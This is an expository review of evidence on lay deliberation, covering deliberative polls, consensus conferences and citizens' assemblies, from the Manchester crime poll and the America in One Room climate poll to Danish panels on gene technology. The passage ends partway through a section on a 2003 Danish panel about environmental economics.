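# Lay deliberation on complex technical value questions: the evidence from deliberative polls, consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies

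## What are deliberative polls, consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies?

Deliberative polls, consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies are ways of finding out what ordinary people think about a public question once they have had time to study it. Organisers choose a group by lottery, give its members briefings and access to experts, and let them discuss the question for anything from a day to most of a year. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public, because its make-up is meant to resemble that of the wider public. Governments have used mini-publics for questions about same-sex marriage, town planning and climate policy. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit research institute, counts 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023. It is harder to judge whether the participants' conclusions are informed, especially when the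 question is technical.

### Why an ordinary poll falls short

*Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), by the economist Anthony Downs, is a classic statement of the problem these formats address. Learning about politics takes time, and it benefits a voter only if it leads to a better choice and that one vote decides the election. Becoming informed is therefore worthwhile only when p × B exceeds c, where p is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is what the voter would gain if the better party won, and c is the cost of becoming informed. With invented figures of £10,000 for B and one in ten million for p, p × B is a tenth of a penny.

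Downs concluded that most citizens have no reason to seek more information than they pick up without trying, from a newspaper at the barber's or small talk with friends. He called this rational ignorance. The electorate might be better off if everyone studied the issues, but each person would get that benefit whether or not they studied, so each leaves it to others.

When pollsters ask people about an unfamiliar issue, many answer anyway. Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop asked survey respondents whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up, and a third gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also judge non-existent policies. Their respondents guessed what a "Monetary Control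 Bill" might be about and answered according to their party loyalties rather than at random. People who said they were interested in politics did so more often than others. Answers to a poll on an unfamiliar question therefore carry some information, but they are hardly considered views of that question. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) write in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that the typical respondent "has barely ever thought about the question before being interviewed".

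James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 as a remedy for voters' weak incentive to inform themselves. A member of a mini-public has more reason to learn about an issue than Downs's voter, being one voice among sixteen or two hundred rather than one among millions. Members are usually paid as well. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), an entry in an online encyclopedia of public participation, puts the usual payment at 75 to 200 US dollars a day. The drawback is that the result describes an opinion the public does not actually hold. It estimates what people would think if they had studied and discussed the issue, which the rest of the population has not done.

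### One assembly from start to finish

A national government that wants advice on whether to build new nuclear reactors might convene a citizens' assembly. It has to set a neutral question and commit publicly to a response. To avoid influencing the result, it hires an outside organisation to run the meetings, ideally with a separate oversight group, as DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises.

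The organisers choose members by sortition, or lottery. They often send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to people picked at random. They then draw from those who say yes, so that the final hundred or so match the population on gender, age, region and some marker of social position such as education. The match covers only those traits, and people who ignore the invitation may differ from the volunteers in ways no census records. For that reason Escobar and Elstub, two researchers who have run several such groups, do not count assemblies as strictly random samples in their introduction, *Forms of Mini-Publics*.

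Meanwhile, a panel of specialists with differing views writes an information kit, for which DemocracyNext suggests 50 to 200 pages of plain language. The panel also draws up a list of witnesses to give evidence and answer questions. For the reactor question, these might include a nuclear engineer, a grid planner, an anti-nuclear campaigner and someone who lives beside the proposed site. Each witness gets the same amount of time. Members can ask for more witnesses if they think a viewpoint is missing.

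DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* describes how an assembly runs. Members first get to know one another and agree on rules for working together, which practitioners call group building. They then hear witnesses in the full session, or plenary, work out in small groups what they have and haven't understood, and put their questions to the experts. Trained facilitators work with the groups and try to make sure everyone gets to speak. In later meetings, members weigh the options and then write drafts, each of which passes between small groups and plenary several times. The organisers may also show drafts to the commissioning government and to interested parties for comments on clarity, which makes the report more usable and lets people with a stake in the outcome see it before the vote.

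Members vote on each recommendation separately. DemocracyNext sets the threshold for including a recommendation at 75 to 80 per cent support. But *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's survey for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), found that assemblies most commonly decide by majority vote and often attach a minority report. The government then receives the assembly's report and responds if it keeps its promise to do so.

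A deliberative poll has the same middle stages as this sequence but begins and ends differently. Interviewers question a random sample before inviting anyone to take part, to record each member's opinion before any instruction. Over a weekend, members discuss the issue in randomly assigned small groups, and each group prepares questions for a plenary panel of experts and politicians. At the end, members answer the same questionnaire again in confidence rather than drafting a document together, and the organisers publish the shift in opinion. Fishkin and Luskin note that many polls add a control group, a separate random sample that does not deliberate, to rule out the week's news as the cause of the shift.

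### How the formats differ

The consensus conference is the smallest of the three main formats. The Danish Board of Technology devised it in 1987 to advise parliament on new technologies. A lay panel questions experts in public and then writes a joint report. The first citizens' assembly met in British Columbia in 2004 to consider the electoral system. The citizens' jury predates all three formats. Ned Crosby created it in the United States in 1971 as a panel of 12 to 24 people who meet for several days in a row.

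The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's collection of 289 cases. The last column follows *Deliberative innovations* (Escobar and Elstub, 2017), a paper for a commission on reform of the Scottish Parliament.

| Format | Average size | Average meeting time | Output | Usual destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Individual survey answers, before and after | Sponsor and mass media |
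| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days | Joint report, by consensus | Parliament and mass media |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, by vote | Parliament, government, sometimes a referendum |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days | Joint recommendations | Sponsor and mass media |

These figures are approximate. The assembly row is based on only six cases. Česnulaitytė counted only processes that a public authority had commissioned, which leaves 14 deliberative polls, whereas Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 worldwide. Escobar and Elstub list consensus conferences as lasting seven or eight days, presumably because they include all the preparatory weekends. The names are also an unreliable guide to size. Canadian and Australian organisers run larger juries than Crosby did, which raises the average to 34, and British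 organisers often use the word "assembly" for something the size of a jury.

The format also doesn't determine how much power a group has. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for three days to decide whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. Česnulaitytė classes this as a deliberative poll, a format that normally ends in a press release. The government resumed construction, as the citizens had recommended.

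### Facts and values in a technical question

Estimating the chance of a severe accident at such a reactor in a given year is a judgment of fact, which concerns how things are or what will happen. The answer may be hard to establish, but it does not depend on what anybody wants. Deciding whether that chance is too high is a value judgment, which concerns what matters, what is acceptable or which risk is worth taking. An engineer who knows the accident odds better than anyone has no special authority on that question. Two people can accept the same odds and still disagree because one worries most about a warming climate and the other about farmland that nobody could use for generations.

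The case for asking lay people about technology rests on this distinction. Experts supply the facts and the public does the weighing, so neither needs the other's competence. In practice, the two kinds of judgment are mixed. For instance, someone has to choose how to express the danger. Expected deaths per unit of electricity put a rare catastrophe and steady deaths from air pollution on the same scale, whereas a description of the worst case makes the catastrophe stand out. Both can be accurate, but choosing between them is already partly a judgment about what matters. Calling something "safe" also involves a value judgment, even when a physicist does it, because how much evidence a person should demand first depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

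What sounds like a value judgment may also rest on a factual belief. A member who calls nuclear waste unacceptable may be expressing a conviction about duties to descendants, or may believe that every container leaks within decades. Evidence about containers could change the second view without affecting the first. If support for the reactor shifts after a briefing, members may therefore have changed their beliefs about the facts while keeping the same values.

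Members also have to judge disputed factual claims. Fishkin and Luskin distinguish undisputed factual information from disputed "empirical premises". The questions that reach the plenary are mostly about consequences, costs and trade-offs on which experts disagree, so a lay member has to decide which expert to believe, usually without being able to check the calculation.

### Four tests of an informed value judgment

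There is no established correct answer to how much reactor risk a country should accept, so nobody can mark a panel's verdict right or wrong. But observers can check how the members reached it, using four tests: the members learn the relevant facts, their choices follow from reasons they can give, they are not steered to the result, and comparable panels given the same question reach similar answers.

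Learning is the easiest to check. Researchers ask members the same factual questions before and after deliberation, and preferably ask a control group too. The weakness of this test is that the score depends on which facts whoever wrote the questions considered relevant. A member can learn how many reactors the country has but not where the spent fuel goes.

The test of reasons is needed because a change of mind proves rather little. Curato, Dryzek and colleagues (2017), in *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research*, point out that large shifts can come early, when people are still preparing to take in information, and that some of these shifts later partly reverse. They want members to work out which reasons support their preferences. Suppose a member backs the reactor because climate change worries her most and she now believes the odds of an accident are low. She has named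 a value and a factual premise, and her vote follows from them. For a whole group, Fishkin and Luskin check whether members' values and factual beliefs predict their policy choices better after discussion than before. Other researchers have built an index of group reasoning for the same purpose.

Steering is harder to define, since every briefing influences its readers and ought to. It is reasonable to count influence as steering when it works only because the other side never got a fair hearing. Organisers can steer through the wording of the question or the choice of witnesses, facilitators through who gets to speak, and members can steer each other. Being watched may also change how members behave. Participedia reports the pollster Everett Ladd's worry that people on television act like model citizens for the cameras. Members who disagree with the rest of their table can do so privately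 in a confidential questionnaire, but not in the show of hands that DemocracyNext suggests for assembly votes.

Repeating the exercise with a fresh panel is the most demanding of the four. Planning cells, a German format from the 1970s, come close because six to ten groups of about 25 people work on the same issue at once, though the organisers then merge their answers into one report. Other formats usually convene only one panel. Participants in Escobar and Elstub's own research believed that another group would produce similar recommendations, which is encouraging but doesn't replace actually convening one.

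Chance alone would produce some disagreement between panels. If the informed public were evenly split on the reactor, about one in five random groups of 16 people would lean at least 11 to 5 one way or the other before any discussion. A random group of 226 would almost never have a majority that lopsided. Contradictory results from two consensus conferences are therefore much weaker evidence of a faulty method than contradictory results from two deliberative polls.

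A panel can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ten panels that read the same one-sided briefing may agree completely because it biased them all. Members may answer every question about accident rates correctly and then vote with the most confident speaker at the table, so even a large, well-measured gain in knowledge does not show whether a panel passes the other three tests.

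## Do participants learn the facts, and does learning change their minds?

Most of the evidence on learning comes from deliberative polls, because they question participants before and after deliberation. The first was held in Manchester in April 1994, on what to do about rising crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes how interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 voters and invited them all to a weekend at a hotel, offering expenses, £50 and a chance to appear on television. The 301 who came had received a booklet setting out the main proposals and the arguments for and against them. They spent five and a half hours in small groups and another five putting questions to experts and to politicians from the three main parties, then filled in the questionnaire again.

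It included a quiz of eight true-or-false statements, half of them about the legal system and half about British politics in general.

| Statement (correct answer) | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe (true) | 50% | 80% |
| Britain has more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined (true) | 20% | 58% |
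| A jury can try a case in a local magistrates' court (false) | 58% | 68% |
| British courts can sentence a murderer to death (false) | 85% | 80% |
| Parliament has about 100 members (false) | 69% | 67% |
| General elections can be at most four years apart (false) | 27% | 25% |
| Britain uses proportional representation (false) | 55% | 55% |
| Nobody can be on the electoral register in two places (false) | 18% | 14% |

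The average score on the legal statements rose from 53 to 71 per cent, while scores on general politics stayed flat. The researchers marked "don't know" as wrong, and a blind guess had an even chance of being right, so members could have raised their scores just by guessing more often. But that would have raised their politics scores too, which suggests that the gains on the legal statements were real. Even so, the 58 per cent score on the life-sentence statement was not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

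Members' views also changed. The average answer shifted by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 questions about policies and their likely effects. Answers to 12 of the 16 questions on punishment shifted, all towards leniency. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.7 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. By the end of the weekend, members still favoured stiffer sentences, and their average support for the death penalty had barely changed, although only 58 per cent of them gave the same answer on the death penalty both times.

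If learning caused these shifts, the people who learned most should have moved most. Luskin and colleagues found roughly that. On four of five groups of policies, members with a perfect final score moved about 8 to 10 per cent of the scale further in the prevailing direction than members who got everything wrong, a sizeable difference given that the average shifts were only 3 to 6 per cent. The researchers used final scores rather than gains because somebody who arrives knowing all the answers has no room to improve. But a final score also reflects what a person knew beforehand, so the result shows that well-informed members moved most but doesn't quite show that new information moved them.

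One of the shifts is hard to explain by information, because it concerned a question no statistic can settle. When required to choose between convicting the innocent and letting the guilty go free, more members chose to let the guilty go free after the weekend than before. Luskin and colleagues point out that speakers had invited members to imagine being wrongly accused, which few of them had probably done before. If that explains the shift, members changed a value judgment because they considered something new when making it, which a factual quiz could not have detected.

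Manchester had no control group, so attitudes to crime might have been softening across the whole country that spring. The researchers think this is implausible because nothing obvious in the news would explain it. At a later American poll with two control groups, most of the shifts remained after comparison with the controls. The results are also unlikely to be due to something peculiar to that weekend, such as one brilliant speaker. In the United States, electricity companies sponsored eight regional polls on future energy supply, and the results were broadly the same each time, even though the members and some of the experts were different. These eight polls could still share a bias from their nearly identical questionnaires and similar sponsors, but that bias wouldn't depend on who attended.

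### A climate poll with an automated moderator

The strongest evidence on a technical subject comes from *America in One Room: Climate and Energy*, a national deliberative poll held online in 2021. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on 962 participants who met in 104 small groups and a control group of 661 people who only answered the questionnaires. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, drew both samples from the same panel.

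Software moderated the small groups. It queued speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted people who had said little and flagged uncivil language. Before moving on from a proposal, it polled the group on whether they had covered the arguments for and against. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. Automation makes large exercises cheaper and prevents differences in moderators' skill or sympathies from affecting the results. People still wrote the agenda and the opening arguments for each proposal.

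Participants' answers differed significantly from their own earlier answers on 66 of 72 policy questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. A stricter test compares their change with any change among the controls over the same weeks. Participants changed significantly more than the controls on 22 of the 27 questions that the researchers singled out because Democrats and Republicans were especially far apart on them.

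Republicans moved furthest, having started furthest from where the sample ended up. On many questions their support for climate action rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more, but most remained wary of a fixed 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. Democrats became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear power plants. These details count somewhat against the suspicion that participants just absorbed a general mood in favour of climate action, since people who had done so would probably have accepted the deadline too.

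Why they changed their minds is less certain. Participants scored higher than before on climate knowledge, agreed more strongly with four statements about climate change being a problem, and worried more about the environment. Those whose belief and worry rose most also moved most on policy. They may have learned the facts first and then adjusted their policy views to match, or they may have become more favourable to climate action as a whole and reported more belief and worry as part of that change. The surveys measured belief, worry and policy views at the same times, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

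A third survey, in October 2022, asked both groups about the coming congressional elections. Among people who had deliberated, those who rated climate as important to their vote were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress, whereas among the controls, rating climate as important was hardly related to that preference. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues found no such contrast for crime, which participants had not discussed. Participants who did not consider climate important were 23 per cent less likely than similar controls to want a Democratic Congress, so taking part did not simply push people towards the Democrats. It seems that a weekend's discussion helped people connect a policy concern with a voting preference, and that the connection lasted a year. This analysis of voting does not show whether the 66 shifts in policy opinion lasted.

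### Information or discussion?

A deliberative poll combines a briefing booklet, weeks of anticipation, conversations at home, expert panels and small groups. If reading the booklet alone produces the changes in knowledge and opinion, a government could mail it to everyone instead of paying to bring participants together.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Queensland and argued in 2003 that most of the change in jurors' opinions came in the information phase, before they discussed the issue together. *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, an overview by the British public participation charity Involve, cites them for the view that information and private reflection change opinions, and notes that other researchers credit discussion with fellow citizens. One jury is too small to settle the matter. The information also came first, so it may have changed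 minds that discussion would have changed if it had started earlier.

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues addressed the problem of order by varying the order in which groups discussed two issues. In March 2002, 133 residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut spent a weekend discussing the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the property taxes from new businesses. Half of the small groups, picked at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire before the weekend, between the two Saturday sessions and at the end. By the middle survey, everyone had received the same invitation and booklet and had the same few weeks to talk at home, so any systematic difference between the halves had to come from the morning session.

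On tax sharing, nearly all the change in opinion came from that session. The researchers used a scale from −1, for keeping all the revenue local, to +1, for sharing it voluntarily or with state incentives. People who had just discussed taxes had moved 0.31 towards sharing, while people who had just discussed the airport had not moved. By the end of the weekend, after discussing taxes too, the airport groups had moved 0.32 in the same direction. Correct answers about tax sharing also rose more in the groups that had discussed it, from 24 to 64 per cent, than in the groups that had not yet done so, from 27 to 34 per cent.

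On the airport, by contrast, both halves had shifted a little by the middle survey, and the gap between them was small enough to be chance. Farrar and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. In the preceding year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. People had presumably heard most of the airport arguments already. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, also stresses this difference in coverage. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because there are only two issues to compare.

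The New Haven and Queensland results, often set against each other, conflict less than they seem to. Each New Haven session included a small-group discussion and a panel of experts answering questions. The experiment therefore shows that attending a session has an effect beyond that of reading the booklet at home. It cannot show whether members changed their minds because of one another or because of the experts. If it was because of the experts, Goodin and Niemeyer could cite the result as support for their view.

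Esterling, Neblo and Lazer (2011), in *Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed about Politics*, compared information alone with information plus discussion. In 2006, twelve members of the US House of Representatives held online meetings about immigration with small groups of their constituents. In each meeting, constituents questioned the politician for 35 minutes and chatted among themselves for 25. The researchers randomly assigned people to read a background paper and attend a meeting, to read the paper only, or to do neither. A week later they asked six factual questions. Someone who would have ranked in the middle of the untreated group reached about its 60th percentile after reading alone, and its 73rd after reading and attending.

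Constituents picked up most of this extra knowledge elsewhere, and hardly any from facts that people mentioned in the meetings. The meeting apparently gave them a reason to pay attention. They were 9 per cent more likely than the people who only read the paper to have talked about immigration outside the experiment. This supports Downs's view that voters lack the motive to learn rather than the ability. It also suggests that dividing a mini-public into an "information phase" and a "discussion phase" is somewhat artificial, because people read more carefully when they expect to discuss what they have read.

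The experiment gave participants only an hour online with a politician, much less than a weekend with opposing experts. Only 37 per cent of the people assigned to a meeting attended one, so Esterling and colleagues had to adjust statistically for those who stayed away. They also tested what people knew about immigration but did not trace whether learning changed their opinions.

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, doubts that opinions follow knowledge at all. The data come from an online deliberative poll in January 2004, in which small groups discussed the Iraq war, trade and the economy. Coders used transcripts from fifteen groups to record who addressed whom and how well each speaker justified the point. Gains in knowledge predicted almost no change in opinion. But people who received well-justified arguments from a more liberal member tended to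 become more liberal on all four issues in the main analysis. Such arguments from more conservative members were associated with becoming more conservative on three of the four.

This is the only one of these studies to look closely at what members said to each other, but it is correlational, because members were not randomly assigned to receive arguments. People who give an extreme answer in one survey also tend to give a milder one in the next, even if nothing happens in between, and this could also explain part of the pattern. Somebody at the conservative end of a group can only hear from more liberal members, so a drift back to the middle would look like persuasion. Westwood's models adjust for party and for how far a person started from the middle of the group, but not for which side they started on. The knowledge measure is also an odd fit, because 24 of its 31 questions were about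 presidential candidates' positions, and knowing a candidate's position on trade is different from knowing how trade affects jobs.

Studies may disagree partly because some topics are more familiar to participants than others. Westwood notes that people already had strong views on Iraq and free trade, whereas many deliberative polls cover obscure subjects that members know little about at the start. Most questions about new technology are unfamiliar, like New Haven's tax question, so learning can affect opinions more. Climate policy doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was both familiar and fiercely partisan in 2021 and opinions still moved.

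### Testing readers instead of members

*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) analysed data on 13 mini-publics and 10,872 voters. None of these voters had taken part in the mini-publics, so the study does not settle whether members learn.

The mini-publics were Citizens' Initiative Reviews, a format that began in Oregon. A panel of 20 to 24 voters spends several days examining an upcoming ballot proposal, then writes a one-page statement of key facts and arguments for the rest of the electorate. In the experiments, researchers showed some voters the panel's statement and others either nothing or the official voter guide, then asked everyone to judge factual claims as true or false. The share who were both correct and confident was higher among people who had seen the statement, by about 10 percentage points for white respondents and about 7 points for Hispanic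 respondents. Education, age, sex and interest in politics made no detectable difference to the gain.

The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a small panel can inform a large electorate at low cost. But it is a rather easy test of learning, because the claims came from the statement that people had just read. It shows that voters took in and believed a page written by a panel of strangers, but it doesn't show what the panelists themselves had learned.

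*How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* (Knobloch and Gastil, 2021) surveyed 318 members across fifteen reviews. Members gave an average answer of 4.65 out of 5 when asked whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision. Those who thought the review had weighed the evidence well were more likely to feel informed but no more likely to have changed their minds. These answers measure confidence, and people who have just given up most of a week have reason to feel that they learned something. In most of the reviews, members also reported their original opinion from memory at the end, because the organisers had not wanted them to commit to a position on arrival. The survey therefore cannot show how much members knew or how far their opinions moved.

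### What a short quiz can miss

The quizzes in these studies are very short. Farrar and colleagues asked only two questions on each topic, and they compare the topics tentatively. With so few questions, scores can rise sharply just because an expert happened to mention one of the answers. Short quizzes can also miss learning, because members get no credit for other facts they learned.

A more serious problem is who chooses the facts. The two largest knowledge gains in Manchester were on Britain's prison population and its number of life sentences. Both facts make British justice look harsh by European standards and would give someone who wanted more people in prison a reason to reconsider. Luskin and colleagues make the same point when explaining why members became more lenient. The quiz contained no comparable fact that might have troubled someone who wanted fewer people in prison. The booklet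 and the panels may have been balanced, but a quiz like this cannot confirm it. Letting opposing advocates each nominate half of the questions would be a simple way to check whether members had learned the facts inconvenient to each side.

Quizzes also leave out the disputed factual claims that members have to judge, because their questions need right answers. The Manchester questionnaire asked whether prison hardens criminals, but as an opinion question, and agreement rose only slightly.

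Some quizzes are less vulnerable to these objections than others. Esterling and colleagues did not warn the politicians or the constituents of a test, and the background paper contained the answers without highlighting them. They also asked their control groups the same questions. This design makes it unlikely that anyone taught to the test, although six questions are a small sample of what there is to know about immigration.

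### Who accepts the invitation

In Manchester, 35 per cent of the people interviewed came to the weekend, compared with 13 per cent in New Haven. Among the New Haven participants, 33 per cent had been to graduate school, compared with 22 per cent of those who stayed away and 12 per cent of the voting population. The Manchester participants were a closer match to the other interviewees, differing significantly on 14 of 102 measures. But before the event, they were already 7 to 11 percentage points more likely than the others to know the answers to five of the eight quiz questions.

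Luskin and colleagues argue that such a head start makes the gains look smaller, because people cannot learn what they already know. There is also some evidence that learning doesn't depend much on education or prior knowledge. In the congressional meetings, people who knew little about politics gained as much as people who knew a lot, and in Manchester schooling did not predict who changed their mind.

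Willingness to take part is harder to dismiss as a source of bias. A person who gives up a weekend to hear about crime policy probably enjoys hearing about policy, and may be more open to changing their mind than a neighbour of the same age, job and education who declined. Most control groups do not solve this problem. In the climate poll, participants had agreed to deliberate, while controls had agreed only to fill in questionnaires. The New Haven study avoids the problem by comparing attendees with other attendees, so its findings about tax sharing are sound for the 133 who came. How the other 900 would have responded is unknown, which matters if the result is meant to represent what the whole public would think.

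### When a changed opinion is a better one

Luskin and colleagues treat shifts in average opinion as a mark of success, arguing that without them a deliberative poll would reveal no more than an ordinary poll. Such shifts are a reasonable test of whether the method has any effect, but not of whether opinions have improved.

A shift may also consist largely of people making up their minds for the first time. Involve describes a Danish deliberative poll in 2000 on joining the euro, in which support rose from 45 to 56 per cent and opposition from 37 to 43 per cent. The share who took neither side fell from 18 per cent to almost nothing. Support grew more than opposition, but the rise in support alone would wrongly suggest that the group had been won over, when it had become more decided.

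Opinions can also improve without changing. Fishkin argues that a view deserves more weight if a person still holds it after seriously considering the arguments against it. A before-and-after survey would record the same result for this person as for someone who paid no attention. A stable opinion is not necessarily a good one, either. Involve cites a citizens' panel on health priorities in which more deliberation made some views easier to change and others more entrenched.

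The most persuasive sign of quality in the Danish poll was that participants learned more of the arguments they disagreed with, as well as those they agreed with, and still knew more three months later. Being able to state the other side's case is closer to an informed value judgment than knowing the size of the prison population, but none of the quiz questions in Manchester, New Haven or the congressional meetings tested for it.

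## Can a lay panel question experts about a new technology?

Each consensus conference panel writes a report, which shows how its members interpreted the experts' disagreements and reasoned from the facts to their recommendations. The reports are therefore useful for judging whether lay people can cope with a technology that specialists are still arguing about. Members don't take a quiz, however, so nobody can say how many facts a panel learned.

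### The Danish procedure

In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health started holding conferences at which experts tried to settle disputes about treatments, beginning with breast cancer screening. Denmark borrowed the format but put lay people on the panel instead of experts (Guston 1998, *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*).

Denmark's parliament created the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, partly to stimulate public debate. Each year the Board asked politicians, organisations and citizens for topics, and it received 172 suggestions for its six projects of 2002 (Heierbacher, *The Danish Board of Technology*). For consensus conferences, it preferred topics that were current, controversial, clearly bounded and hard to discuss without expert knowledge (Hendriks 2005, *Lay Citizen Deliberations*).

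The Board advertised for panel members in newspapers, and volunteers wrote in to describe themselves and explain why they wanted to take part. The Board then picked about 15 people of varied backgrounds who had no special knowledge of the topic or stake in it. This account comes from a 1995 essay for the Context Institute by Richard Sclove, who campaigned to bring the method to the United States. Hendriks describes random selection within population groups instead, so practice may have varied. A panel recruited through advertisements is even more self-selected than the people who accept an invitation to a deliberative poll, because the Board could choose only from people keen enough to write a letter.

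Six to eight specialists on a planning committee checked the introductory material for balance and drew up a list of possible witnesses. The panel met for two preparatory weekends, when members got to know one another, learned the basics, wrote the questions for the conference and chose witnesses from the list. Members of a German planning cell have less control, because the organisers and the commissioning body fix both the topics and the speakers. The experts wrote out their answers in everyday language before the conference.

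The conference itself usually lasted four days. On the first two, the experts answered questions in front of an audience, and the panel withdrew between sessions to clear up misunderstandings and prepare follow-up questions. Members then wrote their report together and presented it in public. Hendriks notes that at some conferences the experts could reply to the report, and the panel could then decide whether to revise it. This let experts point out mistakes without giving them a vote on the conclusions.

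Sclove, in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, considers the open cross-examination on the second day a key part of the method, because the panel has all the experts in the room and can use what one says to challenge another. Members can ask one expert to answer another's objection, and notice if the answer avoids it, without checking anyone's calculations.

### What the panels on gene technology decided

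The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a gene technology research programme. After a 1989 conference on irradiating food, parliament adopted a policy against irradiation, except for dry spices. The conferences may have influenced these later decisions, but other people were also advising parliament.

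In 1992 a panel considered the genetic modification of animals. It judged that engineering new pets would be "entirely unacceptable", but that using the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer would be ethical. Sclove reports that these conclusions influenced later legislation. Since the methods were the same, the panel was making a value judgment about which purposes justify interfering with an animal. It also needed experts to tell it whether modified animals could really help in developing a treatment. If they could not, the panel's reason for allowing the cancer research would no longer apply, but its principle about purposes would be unaffected. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, wrote of this panel that lay people "do as fine a job as an ethicist could". Klüver worked for the Board, which organised the panel, so this praise is not independent,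 but an ethicist might well defend the panel's distinction.

A Danish consensus conference in 1995 considered gene therapy, the treatment of disease by adding genetic material to a patient's cells. According to Participedia, the panel had 11 members. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) lists the organisers' questions, including whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all. Whether patients could pass the genetic changes on to their children is a question of fact, while how much of a health budget the treatment deserves is mostly a question of value, though it also depends on the treatment's cost and effectiveness. At the hearing, experts cited Danish practice in telling the panel that nobody could patent a medical treatment. If panel members relied on this answer to form a view about prices, that view would be only as reliable as the answer.

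In March 1999, 14 citizens questioned 13 experts about genetically modified food. The experts included plant biologists, food regulators, the president of Greenpeace Denmark and the head of the patent department at a food ingredients company. The Danish Board of Technology's *Documento finale della Conferenza di Consenso sui cibi geneticamente modificati* (1999), an Italian translation of the panel's report, is the clearest record of how a panel combined facts and values. It separates the panel's assessments from its recommendations under each question.

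| Subject | What the panel took to be true | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Experts disagree strongly about how dangerous the effects are | Assess the spread of genes before any release, then monitor crops for a period such as seven years |
| Health | There may be a risk, but it is hard to tell whether it exceeds that of other new foods | Decide case by case, with a wide safety margin |
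| Market power | A few large companies supply the seeds and often the matching pesticide | Limit patents to five years and let developing countries use them free of charge |
| Labelling | European rules cover only modifications that a laboratory can detect in the product | Label any use of gene technology in production |
| Liability | It is hard to establish in practice who caused a given harm | Charge all producers a levy to pay for damage |

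The recommendations do not follow from the assessments alone. An uncertain health risk justifies a wide safety margin only if approving a harmful food is worse than delaying a harmless one. The panel evidently believed this but did not argue for it. It reasoned more explicitly about labelling. It said that consumers want to know how their food is made as well as what is in it, and recommended labels that would tell them. But what consumers want is a factual question, and 14 people's impression of public opinion is weak evidence.

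Elsewhere, the panel was careful about what it did not know. It declined to judge whether the approval system worked because Denmark had dealt with too few applications. It could not establish from the experts how much toxin modified crops produce, so it concluded only that if the crops produce more toxin than the pesticide farmers normally spray, the case for growing them in Denmark is weaker. It also understood the experts' disagreement about environmental harm well enough to observe that it had ideological as well as scientific roots.

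The panel's grasp of the biology is harder to assess. The report describes some marker genes as "based on" substances such as antibiotics, but such a gene typically lets a cell survive an antibiotic, so that scientists can pick out the cells they have successfully modified. The error may come from the translation, since the report elsewhere refers correctly to genes for antibiotic resistance. The 14 members also wrote the report together, just after spending two days with experts, and perhaps only two or three of them could have explained it.

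According to Participedia, there is no information on whether the 1999 recommendations entered Danish policy. The overall record is modest. Heierbacher credits one conference with helping to bring about a 1992 ban on requiring blood tests from job applicants. She also cites a survey in which 75 per cent of Danish members of parliament knew of consensus conferences, but only 13 per cent of those, or about a tenth of all members, thought they sometimes led to debates, laws or other initiatives. The method had its closest links to a legislature in Denmark, so a panel elsewhere would probably have less influence.

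### Questioning economists about the price of nature

In May 2003 the Board convened a panel on a method of analysis rather than a material technology. Environmental economists use this method to put a monetary value on things such as clean air or a forest, so that governments can compare the benefits of protecting them with the costs. For *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) attended the public sessions, analysed the documents and interviewed the project's coordinator. He had no access to the panel's private discussions.

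The subject was already political. Denmark's right-of-centre government had promised "more environment for money" and in 2002 had set up an institute to apply cost–benefit analysis to environmental policy. Its director was Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmental scientists distrusted. The Board wanted to avoid a debate for or against the method, so it asked about its strengths and weaknesses. The Board's briefing material opened with the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential.

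Nine of the 19 experts were economists, seven of whom specialised in the environment. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a sociologist, and representatives of a conservation group and Denmark's Ethical Council.

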